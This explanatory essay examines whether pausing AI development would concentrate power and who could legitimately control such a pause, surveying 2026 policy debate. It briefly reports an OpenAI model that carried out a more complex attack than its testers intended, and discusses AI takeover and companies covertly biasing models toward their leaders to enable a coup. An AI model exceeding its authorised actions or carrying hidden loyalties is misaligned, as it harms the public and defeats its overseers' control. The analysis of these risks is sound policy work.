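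They could still be a first step. Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their treaty in which the two governments first make a joint declaration, then set up secure communication channels and warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The September announcement covers part of this early stage.

Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, has proposed going further, with a freeze. If it held both countries at their present levels, the United States would stay about seven months ahead, by the estimate Finke uses. The Chinese government might then object, as smaller companies do, that the pause protected the leader. A common ceiling would let China catch up, but the US government would have to accept losing its lead.

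## Would power be less concentrated without a pause?

Every pause mechanism gives somebody new power. Without a pause, power would be less concentrated if companies and countries stayed at roughly the same level while AI development continued. The leading US labs are roughly level now, and open-weight models are not far behind, but whether this will last is disputed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a study of possible futures in 2035, treats it as an open question whether few or many will be able to build frontier AI.

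AI companies are already powerful. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who, in February 2026, thought it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeded the military research budgets of nearly every country. In a dispute, these companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models.

### The winner of a race

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that if humans keep control of AI, the present race will by default end with one company winning. That company might build a superintelligence strong enough to take over the world, or it might win the AI market the way Google won search. In the second case, its AI would do the jobs of billions of workers, and the company would collect the wages of the whole world economy. It could use that money to buy more and more of everything else.

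In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo worries that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, and says the world would be much better off if they saved those jobs for last. A company whose AI does its research improves that AI faster, and the better AI then does the next round of research. His median estimate is that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2028. A rival a few months behind at that point might be several generations behind by the time it had automated its own research.

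A lead of a few months wouldn't be enough to capture the world's wages, though. If three companies each sold an AI that could replace an accountant, they would compete on price, and most of the savings would go to their customers. Alexander's outcome requires one company to get so far ahead that customers have no real alternative, or a few companies to stop competing.

### How a small group could seize power

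The winner's government would presumably want a share of that power. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, the company gradually merges with the most ambitious parts of the government, and the people at the top of both share the gains. Alexander thinks the outcome might be less peaceful, with the government seizing the company or the company overthrowing the government.

A coup with AI would need fewer people than past coups did. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the competition between the United States and China, notes that authoritarian rulers have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression. Those people can refuse, as when troops ordered into the capital stay in their barracks. If AI did the work, a ruler would need the cooperation of only the few people who could change its instructions. Anthropic makes this point about the Chinese Communist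 Party, but it applies to any government with the same technology.

A company could also prepare a coup by training its models to favour its own leaders, then selling the models to ministries and armies that didn't know about the bias. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish how they train their models, partly so that outsiders can see what values the companies put into them.

He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which are of little use in a domestic power struggle because a president can't become dictator by threatening to bomb American cities. Superintelligence would be useful for everything, including domestic politics, and he sees a very real chance that the United States would stop being a democracy.

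A pause would only partly reduce this danger, because it would block the development of new models but not the use of those that companies already have. A ban on release could even make a coup easier, because company leaders and officials would have the best models to themselves. Plan A pauses development when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and by then AI could replace many of the officials who might refuse an illegal order. The other parts of the plan would have to protect against a coup during that pause.

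### Ten companies by 2035

Those other parts are meant to spread power. Plan A forecasts that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Alexander gives a version with 10 to 15 companies in three to five countries, and contrasts it with a race between about three big labs in each of one or two countries. Both versions assume governments adopt the plan. Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%.

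Under the plan, published research would let other companies copy the leader's methods. A common, gradually rising ceiling would prevent the leader from pulling away while they caught up. Middle powers would also get a share of the world's compute in return for joining, since methods are of little use without chips. Kokotajlo expects AI to become a commodity under these conditions, with many equivalent products competing for customers.

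If the leading company had 100 units of compute and nine others had 25 each, the leader would have 31% of the total, compared with 10% if all ten were equal. Neither share is close to a monopoly. But governments can control companies, so the number of countries may matter more than the number of companies. Ten companies in three countries could be split with four in the United States, four in China and two in the third country. The American and Chinese governments could also each switch off the chips in everyone's data centres. The plan would therefore spread the ability to build AI much more widely than the power to stop it.

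Having ten companies also helps people less if their government allows them to use only three. Alexander points out that the US government can tell foreign companies to block American users, and says they always comply. Users could get around the block with software that hides their location, but he suspects that only technically skilled people would bother.

Most people would also lose the power that comes from having a job. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have one by 2036–37, and the rest live on a citizens' dividend. They would be rich by today's standards but couldn't go on strike, and their income would depend on a government programme. Alexander answers that a slow transition leaves time to argue about such things. Legislatures that still have power at one stage can write rules that preserve it at the next. In a fast race, the winner might finish before the public found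 out what was happening.

### The same plan without the safeguards

In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a critic argued that for every plan that makes AI safe while spreading power, there is a similar plan that makes AI just as safe but leaves the power with the people in charge. The critic thought it would always be rational for those people to choose the second plan, so they would carry it out instead of the first. The critic's example was Plan A without its rule that consumer AI services keep no data about their users. Alexander similarly worries about a government that bans open-weight models without requiring published research.

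Kokotajlo replied that concentration comes in degrees, and that a group of governments, at least some of them democracies, would be much less bad than a single global dictator. In response to the complaint that governments might start Plan A and then make it more authoritarian, he said they could do the same under any other plan, and that Plan A at least puts frontier AI in more companies and countries and lets the public see more of what they do. He thinks the plan would still work fairly well without the ban on open-weight models and with stronger privacy rules.

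The critic thought the only way to avoid concentrating power was to shut down AI development altogether. Even a shutdown might not prevent this. One of Plan A's authors noted that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, because its rivals would have good AI too. If everyone else had shut down, the same project might gain a large advantage.

The nearby-plan argument is convincing for some safeguards but not others, because the United States and China are rivals. They could easily agree to drop the privacy rule, since neither would lose anything to the other. They would find it much harder to drop inspections of each other's data centres, because each relies on them. They might also share research only with each other, and then most of the ten companies in the 2035 forecast might never catch up. The safeguards that protect ordinary people from their own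 governments are therefore the most likely to disappear. The critic conceded that a very alert public could insist on keeping these safeguards, but was extremely pessimistic about this.

### Losing ground to authoritarian states

A pause may also shift power between countries. Carlsmith worries that it could help authoritarian states gain a permanent military and economic advantage. Democracies might regulate AI while authoritarian states don't. A joint pause might give authoritarian states time to catch up, and joint safety reviews might reveal the leading country's methods to them. A pause that froze every country in its current position could avoid this in principle, but he wouldn't be surprised if real pauses cost the democracies some or all of their lead.

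Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. One possible reason is that they doubt anyone could control a superintelligence. If nobody could, it would matter much less which country built one first. But he doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to ignore the danger of permanent authoritarian rule.

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to extend their lead over China to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. It proposes doing this mainly by closing gaps in chip export controls and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the answers of American ones. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, will produce only 4% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also argues that a close race would be less safe, because companies would feel pressure to skip tests and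 governments would be afraid to regulate.

In Anthropic's preferred scenario, a small number of American labs lead the world in 2028. This would keep the Chinese government from dominating AI, but it would give enormous power to a few companies, probably including Anthropic, and to the government that regulates them. It would be safer than Chinese dominance only as long as American institutions could keep those companies and the president in check. Kokotajlo doubts that those institutions could, so he would rather give up most of the American lead.

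A long lead would let the United States pause alone. With a lead of 24 months, it could stop for a year and probably still be ahead. But Carlsmith notes that racing to build such a lead can itself concentrate power, and a government that gained one might prefer to use it for something other than a pause.

Kokotajlo thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that this wouldn't simply help China, because Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Anthropic agrees that Chinese labs rely on American chips and models, but wants to cut off their access. The two policies conflict, because a later American slowdown would do less to slow China if the government had already cut Chinese labs off.

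China's government may have its own reasons to want a pause. Carlsmith suggests that even countries that don't fear losing control of AI might join a pause to stop a single country from trying to gain military supremacy. That argument should appeal most to a country that expects to lose the AI race.

### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a pause would create a regulator whose powers kept growing. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, a blog post from September 2026, he estimates that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the last four years, within a range of threefold to thirtyfold. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $1 million to do with AI today would cost $10 in five years. It would cost about $4,100 at the slowest rate and about four cents at the fastest.

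As with a compute cap, a regulator trying to hold AI at a given level would therefore have to watch more and more companies and countries. Hanson adds that there is no clear line between AI and other software, and that agencies tend to expand even when technology stands still. He sees a real risk that an AI regulator would come to cover most software and hardware. A rule that applied only to the most powerful systems would have the same problem if it held them back much, because more and more developers would reach the limit. Since the rule would have to bind many countries, he thinks it would in effect require a world government.

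When a reader objected that countries have largely controlled nuclear weapons without a world government, Hanson replied that the materials and skills for making them were always far scarcer. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check, so there would be no single global regulator. This makes a world government less necessary, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point about scope, because national inspectors would also have more and more to inspect.

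In an earlier post, *This Time Is Always Different*, Hanson says he knows of no committee that had the power to hold back a big change until it seemed good, and then allowed it. Such bodies have typically blocked the change indefinitely. He also thinks the powers needed for a global pause "seem scary huge". Drug regulators are a partial counterexample, because they hold back each new drug until they're satisfied with it, and they approve many. But they judge one product at a time and have never had to decide whether to allow medicine as a whole. Hanson's point therefore counts more against a general halt than against licensing.

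He also argues that people learn to control things by observing them, so nobody would learn much about powerful AI by preventing it from existing. This is a good objection to stopping early and completely, but it is weaker against Plan A, which would give researchers years to study AI at the level of human experts before anyone built anything stronger.

Hanson would rather rely mostly on legal liability than on a pause, but he says that liability and threats of retaliation work among agents of comparable power. If one company became far more powerful than everyone else, including the government whose courts were supposed to restrain it, liability would no longer work. His alternative therefore depends on power staying spread out without a pause.

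His cost figures give some reason to expect that power would be less concentrated without a pause. If the cost of a given level of performance falls tenfold each year, a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford today's best performance a year from now. By then, though, the leader would have something better. Last year's AI may be good enough for writing letters or diagnosing common illnesses, but it might not be in a cyberwar or an election campaign.

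### How fast would a lead grow?

Followers catch up by copying the leader, while the leader pulls ahead by using its better models for research. Whether a race ends with one winner depends on which effect is larger.

| Widened each month by better models | Closed each month by copying | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 2.9 months |
| 12% | 8% | 15.4 months |
| 12% | 16% | 2.3 months |

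In the first row, power spreads without a pause, and a freeze would only preserve the leader's advantage. In the second, the leader pulls away, and a freeze would prevent that. In the last row, followers copy twice as much, perhaps because companies have to publish their research, and the gap again closes without a pause. Publishing research may therefore spread power more than a pause would, though it would do little for followers without chips.

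Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI suggests that the first effect is growing. But Anthropic's rivals also use AI in their research and were still close behind. A legal speed limit like the one Amodei proposed in November would weaken the first effect without stopping development.

### Time and institutions

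A pause of a few months would change little, because followers would not have time to catch up and governments would not have time to write new rules. A pause of several decades would require the kind of regulator that Hanson fears. A pause of a few years would do more to spread power, but only if it ended as planned.

Hanson sees little reason to think that researchers are close to controlling AI reliably, so a regulator that waited for them could wait a very long time. Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely if the problem remains unsolved. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a stop would last extremely long. She argues that people won't forget about AI if it is as useful as its supporters say, and she sees no reason to trust today's society more than a later one to decide when to start again.

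A pause could also collapse early. Kokotajlo warns that if countries kept building data centres during a pause and then started racing again, they might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. The race would then be faster, and other companies and the public would have less time to react to whoever took the lead, so he wants the new data centres destroyed if the deal breaks down.

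Carlsmith hopes that a pause would give countries time to adopt AI in ways that preserve their checks and balances, but he says it's far from obvious whether some kinds of restraint would make the concentration of power better or worse overall. Much depends on whether legislatures and courts use the time a pause would give them. Plan A relies on Congress as well as the president to control the pace of AI in the United States. If it ran from 2029 to 2040, it would have to last through at least two presidential and five congressional elections, any of which could bring in a government that wanted the chip controls but not the safeguards.

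Without a pause, Congress may have much less time to limit what the president can do with AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Democrats take control of both houses in January. That should give Congress more reason to restrain a Republican president. If Kokotajlo's median estimate is right, that Congress will be the last to take office before AI takes over AI research.

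## How does control over a pause affect whether people accept it as legitimate?

A six-month halt to AI training would stop work at the same companies whether Congress or the president ordered it. Many people would still accept the order from one and reject it from the other, because they think only one has the right to give it.

Political theorists use the word legitimacy in two senses. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule, meaning it is justified in making rules and trying to get others to obey them. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe that it has this right. An institution can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. For example, voters might support a president who halted AI training without legal authority, or resent a law that Congress had passed properly.

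A pause is harder to enforce when people don't accept it as legitimate. Engineers who think a halt is illegitimate are less likely to report violations, and their companies are more likely to sue or move abroad. More inspectors can make up for some of the lost cooperation, but they also give more power to whoever controls the pause, which may be what people objected to.

### The right to rule

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a test for international bodies such as the World Trade Organization in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They rejected two simpler tests. The consent of states proves little by itself, because many governments don't represent their people. Full democracy at the level of the whole world asks too much, because the conditions for it don't exist. Their own test combines several standards:

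- Consent: democratic states continue to agree to the institution.
- Minimal moral acceptability: it doesn't persist in serious injustices, such as violations of basic human rights.
- Comparative benefit: it provides something people couldn't get without it, and no feasible alternative would clearly do better.
- Integrity: it follows its own procedures and pursues the goals it claims to have.
- Accountability: outsiders can get the information they need to judge it, and can challenge both its conduct and its goals.

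The middle three are matters of degree, so an institution has a stronger claim the more fully it meets them.

The third standard is the hardest to apply to an AI pause, because people who expect the next models to be catastrophic will see a large benefit in a halt, while people who think the danger is imaginary will see none. They could agree about how much power a regulator should have and still disagree about whether the one controlling the pause is legitimate. Accountability therefore matters more, because people who can inspect the evidence for a halt may at least come to agree on some of the facts.

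In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that people judge AI governance too much by its results and too little by its procedures, and that political legitimacy requires at least a minimum of democracy. They conclude that much of today's global AI governance falls short. By their reasoning, an auditor who halted AI development at the right moment could still lack the right to do so if the people affected had no say in appointing the auditor or setting the rules. Experts could presumably still apply a limit that an elected body had chosen.

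In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), AI researcher Richard Ngo calls the AI safety community structurally power-seeking, which means that its strategies tend to increase its own power, whatever its members' motives. For example, its members try to gain influence in governments and companies, and to keep some research secret. Ngo argues that societies have strong defences against people who gather power, even those with good intentions, so plans to make AI safe often meet resistance. He therefore recommends strategies that others will see as legitimate, such as informing the public or finding ways to keep power from becoming too concentrated.

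### What the critics of September 2026 objected to

Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development drew criticism within hours. Some critics opposed any slowdown, while others objected mainly to the people who would be in charge of it.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had already argued against a pause in August, after Senator Bernie Sanders asked AI companies for one. In *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, Londoño (2026) blamed some of the summer's incidents on testers who had accidentally given models access to the internet. He took OpenAI's case more seriously, because its model carried out a more complex attack than the testers intended, but he thought the remedy was better testing. He argued that a pause would let attackers catch up with defenders and delay medical research, such as the design of viruses that kill drug-resistant bacteria.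 In *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, also for Cato, Huddleston (2026) wrote that there were better ways to balance the risks without shutting down innovation.

These objections would apply equally to a halt by a company, a president or a parliament. But Cato also objects to the government as the likely controller. In October, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) warned that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk. Clearer limits on officials would address this concern, but not the objections to a halt itself.

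Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, objected to who would be in control. Huang and Isaac, in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, quote him calling the leading companies' plan "a cartel by any other name". He asked whether a few dominant Silicon Valley companies should define the safety rules for the entire world. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley said any regulator "can't be anyone they know", after critics questioned how close Anthropic was to METR and Redwood Research, the evaluators Amodei had mentioned. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent auditors but wanted broad representation so that a handful of entities wouldn't have control.

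Amodei had answered part of this complaint in August, after David Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting companies with low revenue or small training budgets. This addresses whom the rules burden but not Gomez's question about who writes them, since Cohere could be exempt from a rule it had no part in making.

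People who want AI to slow down made the same objection. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, thought the company heads' warnings deserved attention but said "we can't trust the AI industry to regulate itself", according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech*. Greer wanted Congress to act on the advice of independent experts and affected communities. The Tribune's opinion piece *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* welcomes a slowdown but opposes the oversight body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind planned as a public-private partnership, because AI companies would have too much influence over how it is run and financed.

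Sacks mainly objected to the conditions the companies attached. He said nothing prevented them from slowing down by themselves, and that demanding their preferred regulation in exchange would "look like blackmail". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also wanted each company to act alone. He argued that every lab had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models only as fast as it safely could, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026).

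A company that pauses alone gains no power over anyone else, so critics have little reason to object, but its competitors may keep going. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, told developers that they were free to slow down but that their competitors wouldn't. Lawfare similarly argues that no lab paused after the 2023 letter because none could be confident that the others would follow.

President Trump's position is harder to classify. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reports that in July he raised the possibility of further controls on AI development. His administration also held up several releases that summer. In September, however, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, which is an objection to the slowdown itself. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!)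 PRESIDENT". Together, these statements and actions suggest that he objects less to control over AI than to sharing that control.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the industry to write rules for AI. Representative Ted Lieu replied that, by this reasoning, Congress could never pass laws on medicine, energy or aircraft. Lieu's reply is a convincing defense of Congress's right to decide, since legislators can hire experts. But experts who have worked only for AI companies may bring the industry's views with them, so Congress would also need some expertise of its own.

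Sanders seems willing to let either AI companies or Congress control a pause. He called for "a PAUSE on advanced AI development" and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'*. In August he had told the companies that the Senate would act if they didn't, according to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. In late September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would put Congress in charge of the decision, as Greer wanted, but R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that it envisions comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing.

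| Speaker | View of slowing down | Preferred controller |
|---|---|---|
| Londoño | Against a pause | Companies, with clear limits on government |
| Trump | Against, in September | The president |
| Zuckerberg | Each lab should go at a safe pace | Each company for itself |
| Sacks | Companies are free to stop | Each company for itself |
| Nadella | In favour | A broad group, including many countries and companies |
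| Greer | Takes the warnings seriously | Congress, with independent advice |
| Sanders | In favour of a pause and a ban | Companies at first, otherwise Congress |

Moving control from companies to Congress would therefore win over some critics, lose others, and probably make little difference to those who see no need to slow down. Many of the speakers also have commercial interests. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, said AI labs were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. These interests, like Amodei's in staying ahead, are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't refute them.

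### Public consent to end a ban

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Either scientists or the public could therefore keep the ban in force by withholding their support.

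Other plans, such as Finke's, give voters a say only through their governments. Others, such as Alaga and Schuett's, give voters no say because developers or their auditor decide.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* doesn't specify who would measure public support. A referendum, a vote in parliament and an opinion poll could give different answers. The answer would also depend on whose support counts. Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so even unanimous American support would be little evidence of what people want worldwide. Whoever chose the method and the date would have some control over the result. Companies that wanted to resume could pay for advertising, and opponents of resuming could delay the vote until just after an accident.

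The *Statement on Superintelligence* also asks for public support only to lift the ban, not to impose it. A defender could reply that superintelligence might endanger everyone, so the people who want to build it should have to get consent first. *The Tribune*'s piece similarly argues that companies shouldn't alone decide how much risk society accepts. On this view, development without a pause also has a legitimacy problem, because nobody voted for it.

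But a ban on superintelligence could also harm people who never consented to it. If superintelligence would have cured a disease, some patients would die because of the ban. Londoño's examples of medical progress are a weaker objection to this ban than to a general pause, since researchers could still use today's AI to design viruses that kill bacteria. How much each side's lack of consent matters depends on the size of the danger and of the benefits, which nobody has measured.

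### What a poll can and can't show

In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with the *Statement on Superintelligence*, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This is good evidence that many Americans are uneasy about superintelligence. But the figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would lift it one day, and it doesn't show whose proof of safety respondents would believe.

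A general question about "pausing AI" has the same problem. Suppose that, of 100 people:

- 25 would support a halt only if Congress ordered it
- 20 would support one only if the president ordered it
- 15 would support either
- 40 would oppose both.

Most people could support a pause without most people supporting one imposed by Congress or by the president. For example, a poll might find that 60% support a pause, but only 40% support one imposed by Congress and only 35% support one imposed by the president.

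A pollster could test this by randomly dividing 2,000 people into four groups and describing the same pause to each, changing only who orders it. With 500 people in each group, a difference of more than about six percentage points between two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance. If one group were told that the president ordered the pause, its answers would probably depend on who was in office, so support for a long pause might change after an election even if the pause didn't.

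Semafor reports that 272 experts surveyed by MIT gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes before 2030. If they are right, a halt could bring large benefits, but people could accept these estimates and still disagree about whether a president, a regulator or the companies should order it.

### The same halt from four controllers

Suppose every US company must stop training frontier models for six months, after which the halt lapses. The leading companies could agree to this among themselves, the president could order it, Congress could pass a law, or the United States could sign a treaty that also required China to stop. Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standards for international institutions, so for the three domestic versions, "consent" here means the agreement of elected representatives.

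| Standard | Company pact | President | Congress | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | None | One elected person | Elected majorities, at home only | Good if democracies ratify it |
| Moral acceptability | Probably met | Met unless used as punishment | Probably met | Depends on how countries enforce it |
| Comparative benefit | Low if a leading lab stays out | Quick, but doesn't bind China | Slow, and doesn't bind China | Highest if countries can verify it |
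| Integrity | Companies can change their minds | Weak without published grounds | Better, if exemptions are few | Depends on inspections |
| Accountability | Mostly to shareholders | To voters and courts | To voters and courts, after open debate | Indirect, through governments |

The company pact is the weakest option on consent. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, said the public wanted to trust companies to do the right thing alone only up to a point (Ruwitch, 2026, *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*). The pact also carries legal risk, since subscribers have already sued over a much looser supposed agreement. Its advantage is that it binds only those who join. But customers would still have to wait for better models, and Cohere might face pressure to accept rules it didn't help write.

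A presidential order has more democratic authority than the pact, because voters elected the president. But one person makes the decision, and elected legislators may disagree with it. The suspension of Fable 5 shows the risk to integrity, because nobody could tell whether officials had acted to stop a dangerous model or to gain an advantage in a negotiation. A president who published the evidence and applied the same rule to every company would have a much stronger claim to legitimacy.

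Within the United States, Congress has the best claim to public consent for a halt, because it would have to debate the halt openly and opponents could see who voted for it. But the president would also have influence over a halt passed by Congress. Londoño (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules than the administration does, and that any bill has to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so if everyone voted, 34 senators could sustain it.

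Passing a law takes time, which lowers the benefit. A president could begin a halt within a day, whereas Congress might need longer to pass the law than the halt would last. They could share the decision if the president ordered a 30-day halt that lapsed unless Congress extended it. The president could then still act in an emergency but couldn't prolong the halt alone.

A halt by either of them would also bind only American companies, and by the estimate Finke uses, six months could erase most of the American lead. A treaty avoids this loss if both countries comply, so it could offer the largest benefit, but it could also offer none. Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that a pause between rivals fails as soon as one suspects the other of cheating. According to NPR, Amodei says an agreement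 with China must be either reliably verifiable or so limited that cheating wouldn't threaten a country's survival. A six-month halt might meet the second condition more easily than a ten-year one.

China's participation in the treaty would make the halt much more useful, but it wouldn't add to the consent of democratic states, because China isn't one. Canada, Japan or Australia would add a good deal to that consent, though they would contribute less to the halt itself. A treaty that only the United States and China signed could therefore work well and still have a weak claim to rule anyone else, especially if its duties were unequal. Amir thinks middle powers such as Australia can help by drafting standards that neither rival would propose to the other.

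Americans might not have given much consent either. A formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators who vote, but presidents often make international agreements without the Senate. If the president made this one that way, Congress would have no more say than it would over an order. Some Americans would reject a treaty even after a Senate vote. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), an opinion piece, objects that foreign governments aren't bound by the US Constitution and might bring their own restrictions on speech into an international regime. A treaty that limited only training, and gave no one authority over what models may write, would address most of this objection.

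Whether a pause is morally acceptable depends more on how it is enforced than on the halt itself. Going six months without training a new frontier model doesn't violate anyone's basic rights, but imprisoning researchers without trial would, and bombing a data centre with people inside might. The pact involves no such threats. The American government could enforce its own halt with fines and court orders. A treaty might need stronger measures against a country that cheated, and whether the treaty stayed acceptable would depend on who could authorise those measures and on what evidence.

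Accountability is hardest to arrange for people in other countries. If Congress ordered the pause, an American who lost a job because of it could vote against a representative or go to court, but a Canadian whose company was waiting for the next American model could do neither. If the pause were instead set by a treaty that gave Canada a vote, the Canadian could at least press their government to oppose an extension.
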